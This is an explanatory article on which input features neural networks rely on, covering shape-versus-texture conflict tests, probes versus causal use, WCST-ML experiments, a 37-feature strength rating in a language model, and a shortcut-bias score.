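# Which features neural networks prefer: measuring what they learn, what can be read from them, and what explains their behaviour

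## What is a learned feature, and what can be measured about it?

Feature preference is the tendency of a trained neural network to rely on one property of its input more than on another that would have served its task as well or better. In the best-known case, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mostly by surface texture, whereas people go by shape. This makes no difference for most photographs, since things shaped like cats usually have cat fur. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the hairless cat as an exception, because its wrinkly skin is more like an elephant's. One can look for such a preference in a network's outputs or in the numbers it computes along the way, and the two can give opposite answers.

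### Layers, activations and training

A neural network computes its output in steps, or layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero). The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and they serve as the input to the next layer. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, with $x$ for the input, $L$ for the number of layers and $y$ for the output:

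$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, L, \qquad y = a^{(L)}$$

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studies which features networks learn, using generated images of single objects. Each object has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. An image enters the network as 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values each). One of the networks in the study, a narrowed version of the image classifier AlexNet, reduces the image to 29 numbers by the last layer before the output. From those 29 numbers it computes seven scores, one for each class.

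The weights in those sums start out random, and training adjusts them. One runs a batch of labelled examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the labels. Then one computes, for every weight $w$, how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises or falls as that weight changes, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

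where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Hermann and Lampinen used a common variant of it, with 64 images to a batch and 90 passes through the training set.

This loss depends only on the outputs and the labels. If every triangle in the training images is red and every red object is a triangle, weights that track colour can reach the same loss as weights that track shape, and the training objective gives no reason to favour either. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

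### What "feature" and "representation" mean

A feature, here, is a property of the input. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines it as $f(I)$, the result of applying some function $f$ to the input $I$. Examples are the colour of the object in an image and whether a sentence contains the words "to be or not to be". A feature defined this way doesn't depend on a network, so a triangle in an image is red whether or not any network has processed the image.

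A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces in a layer. For the image above, it is the list of 29 numbers. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the usual view that representations capture more abstract patterns in deeper layers.

Many researchers instead use "feature" for something inside the network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace inside the network as a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) attributes the confusion to the use of "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation (the internal pattern) and its content (what the pattern stands for), which philosophers distinguish.

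Defining a feature as a property of the input is more useful for studying preferences, because we can ask separately whether a network encodes a feature and whether it uses it. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues give, an internal pattern that indicates colour but has no effect on the output is not a feature, which rules out features that are encoded but unused.

### Four questions about a feature

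Given a dataset, a network trained on it and some feature of the inputs, there are four things to ask.

1. Does the feature predict the label? This is the feature's predictivity, and it is a fact about the training data, which one can compute before any network exists. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a feature value $z$ that can be positive or negative, Hermann and colleagues define it as $\Pr(y = \text{sign}(z))$. A value of 0.5 is then chance and 1 is a perfect indicator.
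2. Do the network's outputs follow the feature? This is reliance. It shows only on inputs where the candidate features disagree, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin (a conflict test), because everywhere else they all point to the same output.
3. Can one read the feature from the activations? This is decodability. The usual tool is a linear probe: freeze the network, then fit a linear model that predicts the feature's value from the activations of one layer.
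4. How much does the feature account for? If the thing to account for is the activations, the answer is the variance explained, meaning the share of their variation that goes with the feature's value. If it is the network's behaviour, the answer is causal use: edit the activations so that they encode a different value of the feature, and see whether the output changes as expected.

Reliance and causal use both concern the network's output. Researchers measure reliance by changing the input, and test causal use by changing the activations while keeping the input fixed. If a network's outputs depend on colour, it must carry information about colour somewhere inside, but the pattern a probe detects might not be the one that later layers use.

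An answer to one of these questions mostly doesn't settle the others. A network may not rely on a highly predictive feature, because reliance also depends on how easily the network can extract the feature, which Hermann and colleagues call availability. They found that networks relied more on the less predictive of two features when it was sufficiently available. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) warns that a probe can predict a feature well even if later computations don't or can't use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates six levels of claim about a feature inside a network. The lowest is that the activations carry some statistical trace of the feature. A higher level is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour, and the highest is an account of the computation that predicts results it was not fitted to. The paper describes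 the levels as "evidential commitments rather than a universal chain of logical implications."

So "the network has learned colour" is ambiguous. It could mean that the outputs follow colour, that a probe can recover colour, or that colour accounts for much of the activity in some layer. It can easily be true in one sense and false in another.

### "Predictive" and "explanatory"

The literature does not consistently use "predictive power" for what one can read from the activations and "explanatory power" for what a feature accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues call much of their own vocabulary "heavily overloaded", and these two terms are more overloaded than most.

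The word "predictive" is ambiguous, partly because prediction can run in either direction. Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, and they distinguish decoding models from encoding models. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a decoding model as one that predicts properties of the stimulus from brain responses, and an encoding model as one that predicts brain responses from properties of the stimulus. A probe is a decoding model applied to an artificial network. Variance explained comes from work with encoding models, where researchers use it to quantify how much of the neural response a set of features can explain (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

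Other papers use "predictivity" and "explanation" differently. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), predictivity is how accurately a model reproduces recorded brain activity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that most machine learning researchers work on prediction while interpretability researchers work on explanation, which means finding the structures that cause a network's predictions. This is a far more demanding notion of explanation than a share of variance. Causal use also has several names. Shi and colleagues use "causal deployment" for something close to it, and *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses "steerability" for whether a model uses a decodable signal.

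From here on, "predictive power" means decodability, which is how accurately a probe recovers the feature from the activations. "Explanatory power" can mean either variance explained or causal use, so it's safer to say which is meant.

Predictive power is also different from predictivity. Predictivity is how well a feature predicts the label, regardless of any network. Predictive power is how well a probe can predict the feature from a network's activations, and measuring it requires no labels except the feature's own values, which are used to fit the probe. Hermann and Lampinen found that a probe could read colour in their images perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. That network had never seen a label, so colour's predictivity for a task could not explain why colour was decodable.

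### A worked example

A toy case shows how far the answers can diverge. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with even odds. A network turns them into a representation with two activations, $(3a,\ 0.3b)$, and its output is the sign of $b$, which it gets from the sign of the second activation. There are only four possible cases:

| $a$ | $b$ | Representation | Output |
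|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (3, 0.3) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (3, −0.3) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 0.3) | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −0.3) | −1 |

Probes can decode both features perfectly by dividing the first activation by 3 to get $a$ and the second by 0.3 to get $b$.

The variance is another matter. Both activations average zero, so the variance of each is the average of its square: $3^2 = 9$ for the first and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for the second, or 9.09 in total. Knowing $a$ fixes the first activation exactly and, because the features are independent, gives no information about the second. For $b$ it is the other way round. Hence:

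$$\text{share explained by } a = \frac{9}{9.09} \approx 99\%, \qquad \text{share explained by } b = \frac{0.09}{9.09} \approx 1\%$$

Yet only $b$ affects the output. Changing the second activation from 0.3 to −0.3 flips the output, while changing the first from 3 to −3, or even to 1,000, has no effect. Someone who plotted these representations would see two widely separated clusters, sorted by $a$, and might well conclude that the network relies mainly on $a$.

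Predictivity depends on the label, which the example does not specify. If the label is $b$, the network is always right. If the label is $a$, the network is right half the time, no better than chance, even though $a$ is perfectly decodable and accounts for 99% of the variance. Switching the label between $a$ and $b$ changes the predictivity of both features but none of the other numbers in the example.

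This result depends on the choice of the factors 3 and 0.3. If we multiply the second activation by 100, the representation becomes $(3a,\ 30b)$ and $b$ explains 900/909, or 99%, of the variance, but the outputs stay the same in all four cases. Here the split in variance reflects the scale at which the network happens to represent each feature.

Variance still matters, because a feature encoded in small numbers is easier to disturb. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to both activations, the sign of the first still matches $a$ about 99.9% of the time, but the sign of the second matches $b$ only about 62% of the time. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge something similar about real networks, that differences in variance affect how large a change to the representation it takes to change behaviour. They also describe a similar but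 smaller gap in a network trained to report two features, one simple and one complicated. The network got both right on new inputs, but in its last layer before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one around 5%.

### Correct until conditions change

A network that gets the right answers may not get them from the right feature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which cars mostly stand on highways. The classifier can score well by recognising highways, and it will also score well on a test set if the test photographs come from the same source. The problem is more serious in medicine. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting such problems in medical imaging, cites models that used chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, or collapsed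 lung. Because a drain is a treatment for the condition, such a model does best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

The highway and the chest drain are shortcut features, which work on the training distribution and fail when conditions change. The core feature is the one that defines the intended task, such as the car itself or the state of the lung. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly, as one that, during training but not in deployment, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. This definition seems too narrow here. In the red triangle example, shape already determines the label, so colour adds no information and would not count as spurious, even though a network can rely on colour entirely.

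*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) shows that the failure can be complete. Its models controlled a robot that had to place a cup on a left or right target, following a written instruction. In the training demonstrations, the cup was purple with a blue towel in the background whenever the instruction was "left", and green with no towel whenever it was "right", so the scene predicted the task as well as the words did. One model succeeded in 100% of trials that kept these pairings. When the scene indicated one side and the instruction the other, it succeeded in 0% and always went for the side the scene indicated. A closely related model, trained on the same demonstrations but with a different pretrained vision-language component, still succeeded in 47.5% of these trials.

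The researchers then retrained the failing model with a method that makes the visual cue less reliable during training, and it succeeded in all of the crossed trials. They trained each model only once and ran twenty trials per combination, so the percentages are approximate. When Gerigk and colleagues fitted linear probes to models trained this way, the probes could still identify from the image pathway which task the scene went with, so the method did not work by removing the cue.

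## How can one tell which of several sufficient features a network relies on?

The crossed trials Gerigk and colleagues ran on their robot models are an example of a conflict test, which follows the same three steps for any network and any features.

1. Train the network on data in which the candidate features always agree. Suppose every triangle is red, every square is green and every circle is blue, and the labels are 1, 2 and 3. Colour alone gives the right label every time, and so does shape.
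2. Give the trained network inputs on which the features disagree, such as a red square.
3. Score the outputs once as if colour determined the label and once as if shape did. For the red square, an output of 1 counts for colour, 2 counts for shape, and 3 counts for neither.

The test doesn't require access to the activations or a correct answer for the red square, since the training data don't determine whether it belongs with 1 or 2. Because both features predict the training labels perfectly, a difference in predictivity can't explain the result. When one feature does predict better, even an ideal classifier would favour it, so the measurement has to account for that. Hermann and colleagues do this with a score they call shortcut bias.

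### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They took networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, where texture and shape mostly agree, and built only the conflicting images. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image), chose the shape 22.1% of the time. The same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so the architecture alone did not determine the preference.

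This score ignores answers that match neither feature. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Answers that match neither feature are common with these images because many of them are hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues counted answers over the full set of ImageNet labels, convolutional networks matched the shape an average of 4% of the time and the texture 21%. In their replacement benchmark, each image isolates one cue, and ResNet-50's texture preference falls from 0.77 to 0.49.

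That lower figure doesn't quite refute the original finding, because a network might recognise shape and texture equally well in isolation and still follow texture whenever the two conflict. The shape and texture images also come from different categories (clocks and hourglasses for shape, strawberries and brain coral for texture), which could explain some of the difference.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed features instead of setting them against each other. Their ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled images. Removing a feature shows whether a network can classify accurately without it. If two features are redundant, a network may classify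 accurately with either one removed and still follow the same one every time they conflict.

Burgert and colleagues also object to the conflict test itself, and this objection seems more serious. In the original images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so the images contain more texture than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture shifts the scores. The outcome of a conflict test therefore depends partly on how strongly the experimenter presents each feature.

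Evidence on whether current vision models rely on shape or texture is mixed. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report a shape bias of 20% to 40% for standard networks. They raised ResNet-50's to between 90% and 94% by training it on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved over time, roughly as an infant's vision does. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard vision encoders mostly follow texture, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that recent models do process shape, because probes can still separate object from background when textures are random. This shows that the separation can be decoded from the models, but not whether they would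 classify by shape or texture.

In models that combine vision with language, the measured preference also depends on how the question is worded. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape preferences of about 53% to 74% in these models and found that changing the prompt alone could move the figure as low as 49% or as high as 72%.

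In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested seven other feature conflicts on newer models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and InternVL3.5 families. Only three preferences had the same direction in every model, and one of those, for foreground over background, was slight (at most 56.5%). When a written word conflicted with the object in the picture, the smallest Qwen3.5 model named the pictured object 29.4% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter model 96.5% of the time. Explicitly asking for the text raised Gemma-4-12B's share of text answers from 6.6% to 98.7%. But asking for a particular colour channel made little difference, and probes could decode the colour channels only weakly at any depth.

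However, a model can still favour text when explicitly asked about another feature. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, used the Stroop task from psychology, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink colour only about 20% of the time. Scrambling the letters into a nonword raised the ink figure to about 78%, so CLIP could detect the ink colour. Another model, Qwen2-VL, named the ink colour correctly 60.0% of the time when the prompt only asked for it, and 31.1% of the time when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the word. These preferences therefore hold for a particular model, pair of features and question, rather than for vision models in general.

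### Equally predictive features: the WCST-ML experiments

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) controlled how well each feature predicts the label by choosing which combinations of features appear in training. An experimenter can't control this with photographs. Their method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which patients have to work out which property of a card to sort by.

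Suppose there are $K$ features and each has $L$ possible values, numbered 1 to $L$. With two features, write $X_{ij}$ for an image with colour $i$ and shape $j$. If one lays out all the combinations in a grid, the training set contains only the diagonal, where the numbers match:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{diag}} = \bigcup_{1 \le i \le L} (X_{ii},\ Y_{ii} = i)$$

The test set covers the whole grid. Write $v$ for one combination of values, $v_k$ for the value of feature $k$ in it, and $X_v$ for an image with that combination. The unbiased accuracy of a network $f$ for feature $k$ is the probability that its output equals that feature's value, averaged over all $L^K$ combinations:

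$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{v} P\big(f(X_v) = v_k\big)$$

With three colours and three shapes, each numbered 1 to 3, there are nine combinations. A network that relies only on colour is right on all nine when the labels follow colour, so its unbiased accuracy for colour is 1. When the labels follow shape, it is right only on the three combinations where colour and shape have the same number, so its unbiased accuracy for shape is 1/3. With $L$ colours and $L$ shapes, its accuracy for shape is $1/L$, because each colour shares its number with exactly one shape.

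Random guessing also gives $1/L$, so a score of 33% for shape is hard to interpret without the score for colour. If colour scores 100%, the network relies on colour, and if every feature scores 33%, it relies on none of them.

Scimeca and colleagues tested a plain feed-forward network, a small convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information across them. They trained each from ten random starting points. They first used DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background, with colour added. Colour, scale, shape and orientation each perfectly predicted the three labels. All three architectures followed colour, with unbiased accuracy near 100%. For the feed-forward network and the ViT, unbiased accuracy on the other three features was 33.3%, which is chance level. ResNet20 followed colour slightly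 less completely and relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

The second dataset, UTKFace, contains 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. With two values per feature, the floor is 50%. No feature dominated as colour had in DSprites, but all three architectures preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers removed the leading feature from the set of predictors, the networks relied most on the next one, which was scale in DSprites and gender in UTKFace. The order seems to depend mostly on the features, at least across these three architectures. This raises a fairness concern, because a network can rely on ethnicity even when age would predict the label equally well.

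### Where the preferred solutions lie

Many settings of the weights fit the diagonal data, and Scimeca and colleagues asked whether some are easier to find than others. Training on the diagonal almost never produces a network that follows orientation, so they made one by training on the full grid with orientation as the label. They did the same for every other feature to keep the comparison fair, and then examined ResNet20 in three ways.

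They first moved the weights in random directions and measured the loss on the diagonal data. The loss rose slowly around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation solution, so the colour solution is flatter.

They then measured basins of attraction by pushing a solution's weights some distance in a random direction, retraining for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and checking which feature the new network followed. Networks that started far from the colour solution still came to follow colour. The farther networks started from the shape, scale or orientation solutions, the more often they followed colour too.

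Lastly, they joined pairs of solutions by a curve through weight space along which the diagonal loss stayed near zero. Along the curve, the feature the network followed usually switched once, and quickly. On the curve between the colour and orientation solutions, the switch came near the orientation end, so most networks on it followed colour.

Their explanation is that simple functions take up more of the weight space. They draw on an earlier theoretical result that, for weights drawn at random, the probability of getting a function $f$ obeys roughly

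$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. One can't compute that length exactly. As a stand-in they trained ResNet20s of different widths and recorded how many parameters it took to fit each feature's labels with under 1% training error.

| Feature (DSprites) | Order of preference | Order of basin size | Parameters needed |
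|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly, and the basins nearly do. This is decent but indirect evidence that colour solutions are more abundant. The experiments sampled the surroundings of a few solutions and some curves between them, in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, rather than counting solutions. The results for faces are weaker. The retrained networks did not settle on a clear feature, and the loss was steeper around the gender solution than around the age solution, although the networks preferred gender to age. The parameter counts also come from a single family of networks, so they may measure how hard each feature is for a ResNet more than how complex the feature is in itself, which would make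 them close to a measure of availability.

### Rating 37 features of text

The DSprites experiments ranked four features. A 2026 study of feature strength in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, examined whether one could rank dozens of features and give each a number that predicts which of any two the model will rely on.

The study used 37 properties of a text passage, each with two values. Some are stylistic, such as whether the passage is in Spanish or English, or hedged or confident. Others concern content, such as whether it makes false claims or gives harmful advice, and a few are planted marks like a random string of characters. Of the 666 pairs of properties, 663 allow all four combinations of values. For language and code, for example, the training set might contain Spanish code labelled X and English prose labelled Y, and the test set would then contain Spanish prose and English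 code. Swapping the training and test combinations gives a second contest for each pair, for a total of 1,326.

The study mainly compared two ways of making a classifier. Fine-tuning continues to train all of the model's weights until the model answers X or Y correctly. Probing leaves the weights unchanged and fits a linear classifier to the model's activations, averaged over the passage. A probe's labels usually single out one feature, but here they fit two equally well, and the study records which one the probe follows.

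The score for a contest is a margin in log-odds. On a conflict passage, feature $A$ indicates one label and feature $B$ the other. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives to $A$'s label and $p_B$ the probability for $B$'s. The margin averages over the two kinds of conflict passage:

$$m(A, B) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\bigg|_{\text{first kind}} + \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\bigg|_{\text{second kind}}\right]$$

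The margin is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier gives Spanish prose a 99% chance of being X, the label that went with Spanish. The log-odds for language are then ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6. If it gives English code an 80% chance of being Y, the label that went with English, the log-odds for language are ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4. The margin is (4.6 + 1.4)/2 = 3.0 nats in favour of language, or odds of about 20 to 1. Because the margin averages over both kinds of passage, a classifier that always answered X would have a margin of zero, with a positive number from one kind and an equal negative number from the other.

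The study then gives every feature a strength $s$ such that

$$m(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the expected result depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. In the invented example, suppose language beats code by 3.0 nats, code beats hedging by 2.0, and language beats hedging by 5.6. No three ratings fit these margins exactly, because 3.0 + 2.0 is only 5.0. With hedging set to 0, the least-squares fit gives code 2.2 and language 5.4, so the fitted margins are 3.2, 2.2 and 5.4, each off by 0.2. Adding the same amount to every rating would leave these margins unchanged.

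To test the ratings, the study refitted them with one pair left out and predicted that pair.

| | Fine-tuning | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to margins of left-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

This is a strong result, given that 37 numbers replace 663 margins. But it doesn't let anyone predict the strength of a new feature, because both features in a left-out pair still appear in dozens of other contests. The rankings carry over to four larger models, two of them from other families. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation with these models was 0.98 to 0.99 for probing and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

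#### Probes and fine-tuned models follow different features

The study describes the two sets of strengths as only weakly correlated, though the rank correlation over all 37 features is 0.63, which is perhaps better described as moderate. This is still too low for a probe to reliably predict what the fine-tuned model would do.

For probes, the size of a feature's effect on the activations predicts its strength well, and there is a simple reason. Suppose that feature $A$ shifts the average activations by $+\mathbf{a}$ or $-\mathbf{a}$ around some baseline, and $B$ shifts them by $+\mathbf{b}$ or $-\mathbf{b}$. In training, the two classes sit at $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$ and $-\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}$, so a simple probe reads along the direction $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. A conflict passage sits at $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}$, and its score is

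$$(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}) \cdot (\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}) = \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert^2$$

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more, and its margin is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, which is the form the ratings assume. The toy network described earlier has the representation $(3a,\ 0.3b)$, and its output follows $b$. A probe trained where $a$ and $b$ agree would nevertheless score the case $a = +1$, $b = -1$ at 9 − 0.09 = 8.91, strongly favouring $a$.

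Activation differences predict fine-tuning strength less well. Their rank correlation with it is 0.63 when they are measured over the whole passage, and 0.85 when they are measured only at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The planted marks account for much of the gap, since many affect fine-tuning far more than their activation differences would suggest. The study did not establish why, but it suggests that averaging over the passage may dilute a mark that appears only once, while fine-tuning can still exploit it.

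#### Weak features, and attempts to strengthen them

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (writing that replaces letters with digits), both of which show throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to catch lying will therefore probably learn tone or format if the lies in its training data also differ from the truthful passages in those ways.

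Making the lies more blatant had less effect than one might expect. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, a calm passage made entirely of false sentences explained that underground clockwork engines produce the ocean tides. The classifier still followed the calm tone, by 5.6 nats. Across features, intensifying the weaker one moved fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 nats on average and probes by about 0.22, and it changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests.

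Naming the wanted feature in the prompt worked better, at least for fine-tuning. For example, an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain shifts the classifier towards that feature. Naming moved the result in the right direction in the large majority of cases, though it weakened some features that were already very strong. With a 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even for lying. Probe results hardly changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected its activations. So naming a feature changes the model's answer but leaves its representation of the passage mostly unchanged.

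One can also break the correlation between the features in the training data. When the study added one of the two conflicting combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier generalised correctly to the other combination in 69% of pairs. Generalisation failed systematically once the gap in strength between the features passed about 12.7 nats, mostly for features such as lying.

#### Where the ratings fail

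Reversing the correlation between two features in training usually doesn't change which one the model follows, but there are exceptions. After fine-tuning on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model followed mood. After fine-tuning on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it followed confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed whether the model followed sycophancy or hedging, and whether it followed sycophancy or the use of parentheses. A single strength rating for each feature cannot explain these changes. They occur almost only with fine-tuning, and more often when the two features are correlated in the activations, but the study found no rule that predicts them.

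Results are also unreliable when two features have similar strengths. In such cases, about 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave nearly every input the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

AI systems ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author worries most about the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked, with only spot checks by a person. The author is about 80% confident that the overall story is right, but thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong. The broad ranking is probably right, since it carries over well to other models, but those comparisons use the same kind of generated text and would share its flaws.

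### Features that nobody has labelled

A conflict test can only detect reliance on features that the experimenter has labelled. In the UTKFace experiments, the networks classified 100% of new diagonal images correctly, but none of the three labelled features accounted for this by itself. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used some unlabelled cue. That is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a network that took a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age would also be perfect on the diagonal, and its unbiased accuracy would be 75% for each feature.

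With three or more labels, an output that matches none of the measured features may mean that the network relies on a feature nobody measured. With two features and two labels, as in the Qwen study, this can't happen, because every answer on a conflict passage matches one feature or the other. If the classifier were following some third property that usually goes with Spanish, the test would wrongly show that it relied on language. "Language" itself includes several properties, such as accented letters, common short words and the way the model splits Spanish into tokens, and the rating doesn't measure them separately.

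The study checked some alternative explanations. Passage length predicted which feature won 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did so 50% of the time, all close to chance. A classifier that only counts words was right about 67% of the time, which the study attributes to the distinctive vocabularies of features such as language and code. Such checks can rule out only explanations that someone has thought of, and each new one needs its own labels and conflicting inputs.

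## Why would a network prefer a less reliable feature?

When two features predict the labels equally well, a network can prefer either one without making more mistakes in training. A preference for the less predictive feature is harder to explain, because the network then makes more mistakes than it needs to. Hermann and colleagues attribute this preference to availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use a feature. Availability and predictivity are hard to separate in photographs, where a background may fill most of the image and usually match the label. The researchers therefore generated data in which they could set each one independently.

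### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Every example has a label $y$, equal to +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. The generator draws the two numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose centre depends on the label:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

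The sign of either number can be used to guess the label. The guess is right half the time when $\mu$ is zero, and more often as $\mu$ increases. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04. The remaining parameter, $\sigma_{sc}$, sets how closely the two numbers vary together among examples with the same label.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Its input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers that encodes both of them, and two settings control how easy each one is to recover:

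- **Amplification** sets the scale. Feature $i$ contributes $e_i = \alpha_i w_i z_i$ to the input, where $w_i$ is a random direction of length 1. Doubling $\alpha_i$ doubles the feature's mark on the input. This stands in for features that are large or repeated, such as a texture that covers a whole image.
- **Nesting** sets the depth. The generator passes $e_i$ through $\eta_i$ layers of a random network with a nonlinear function (tanh), so that a trained network has to undo more steps to recover the feature.

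The input is the sum of the two encodings. Neither setting changes how often a feature's sign matches the label. "Shortcut" means the more available and less predictive feature, and "core" means the other one. The names don't refer to an intended task.

### The shortcut-bias score

Even an ideal classifier would usually make some use of the shortcut, because two imperfect indicators tend to be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors that the distribution allows. They collect decisions from both on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and compute

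$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right| \right)$$

where $n$ is the number of grid points and $\hat{y}_i$ is the decision at point $i$, coded as 0 or 1. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that follows both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is then

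$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

If the core has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, with $\sigma_{sc} = 0.6$ as in the main experiments, the optimal classifier adds the two numbers with weights proportional to $\mu_c - \sigma_{sc}\mu_s \approx 0.66$ for the core and $\mu_s - \sigma_{sc}\mu_c \approx 0.27$ for the shortcut. Its reliance, computed on the grid, is about −0.67. A network that followed both features equally would have a reliance of 0, and so a shortcut bias of 0.67. A positive shortcut bias therefore means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, not necessarily that it prefers the shortcut to the core feature.

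The score counts going against the shortcut as reliance on it, because the formula uses absolute values. This matters when the shortcut's predictivity is below about 0.78 in this setting. The optimal weight on the shortcut is then negative, because its main use is to cancel variation that it shares with the core feature.

### Scale, depth and nonlinearity

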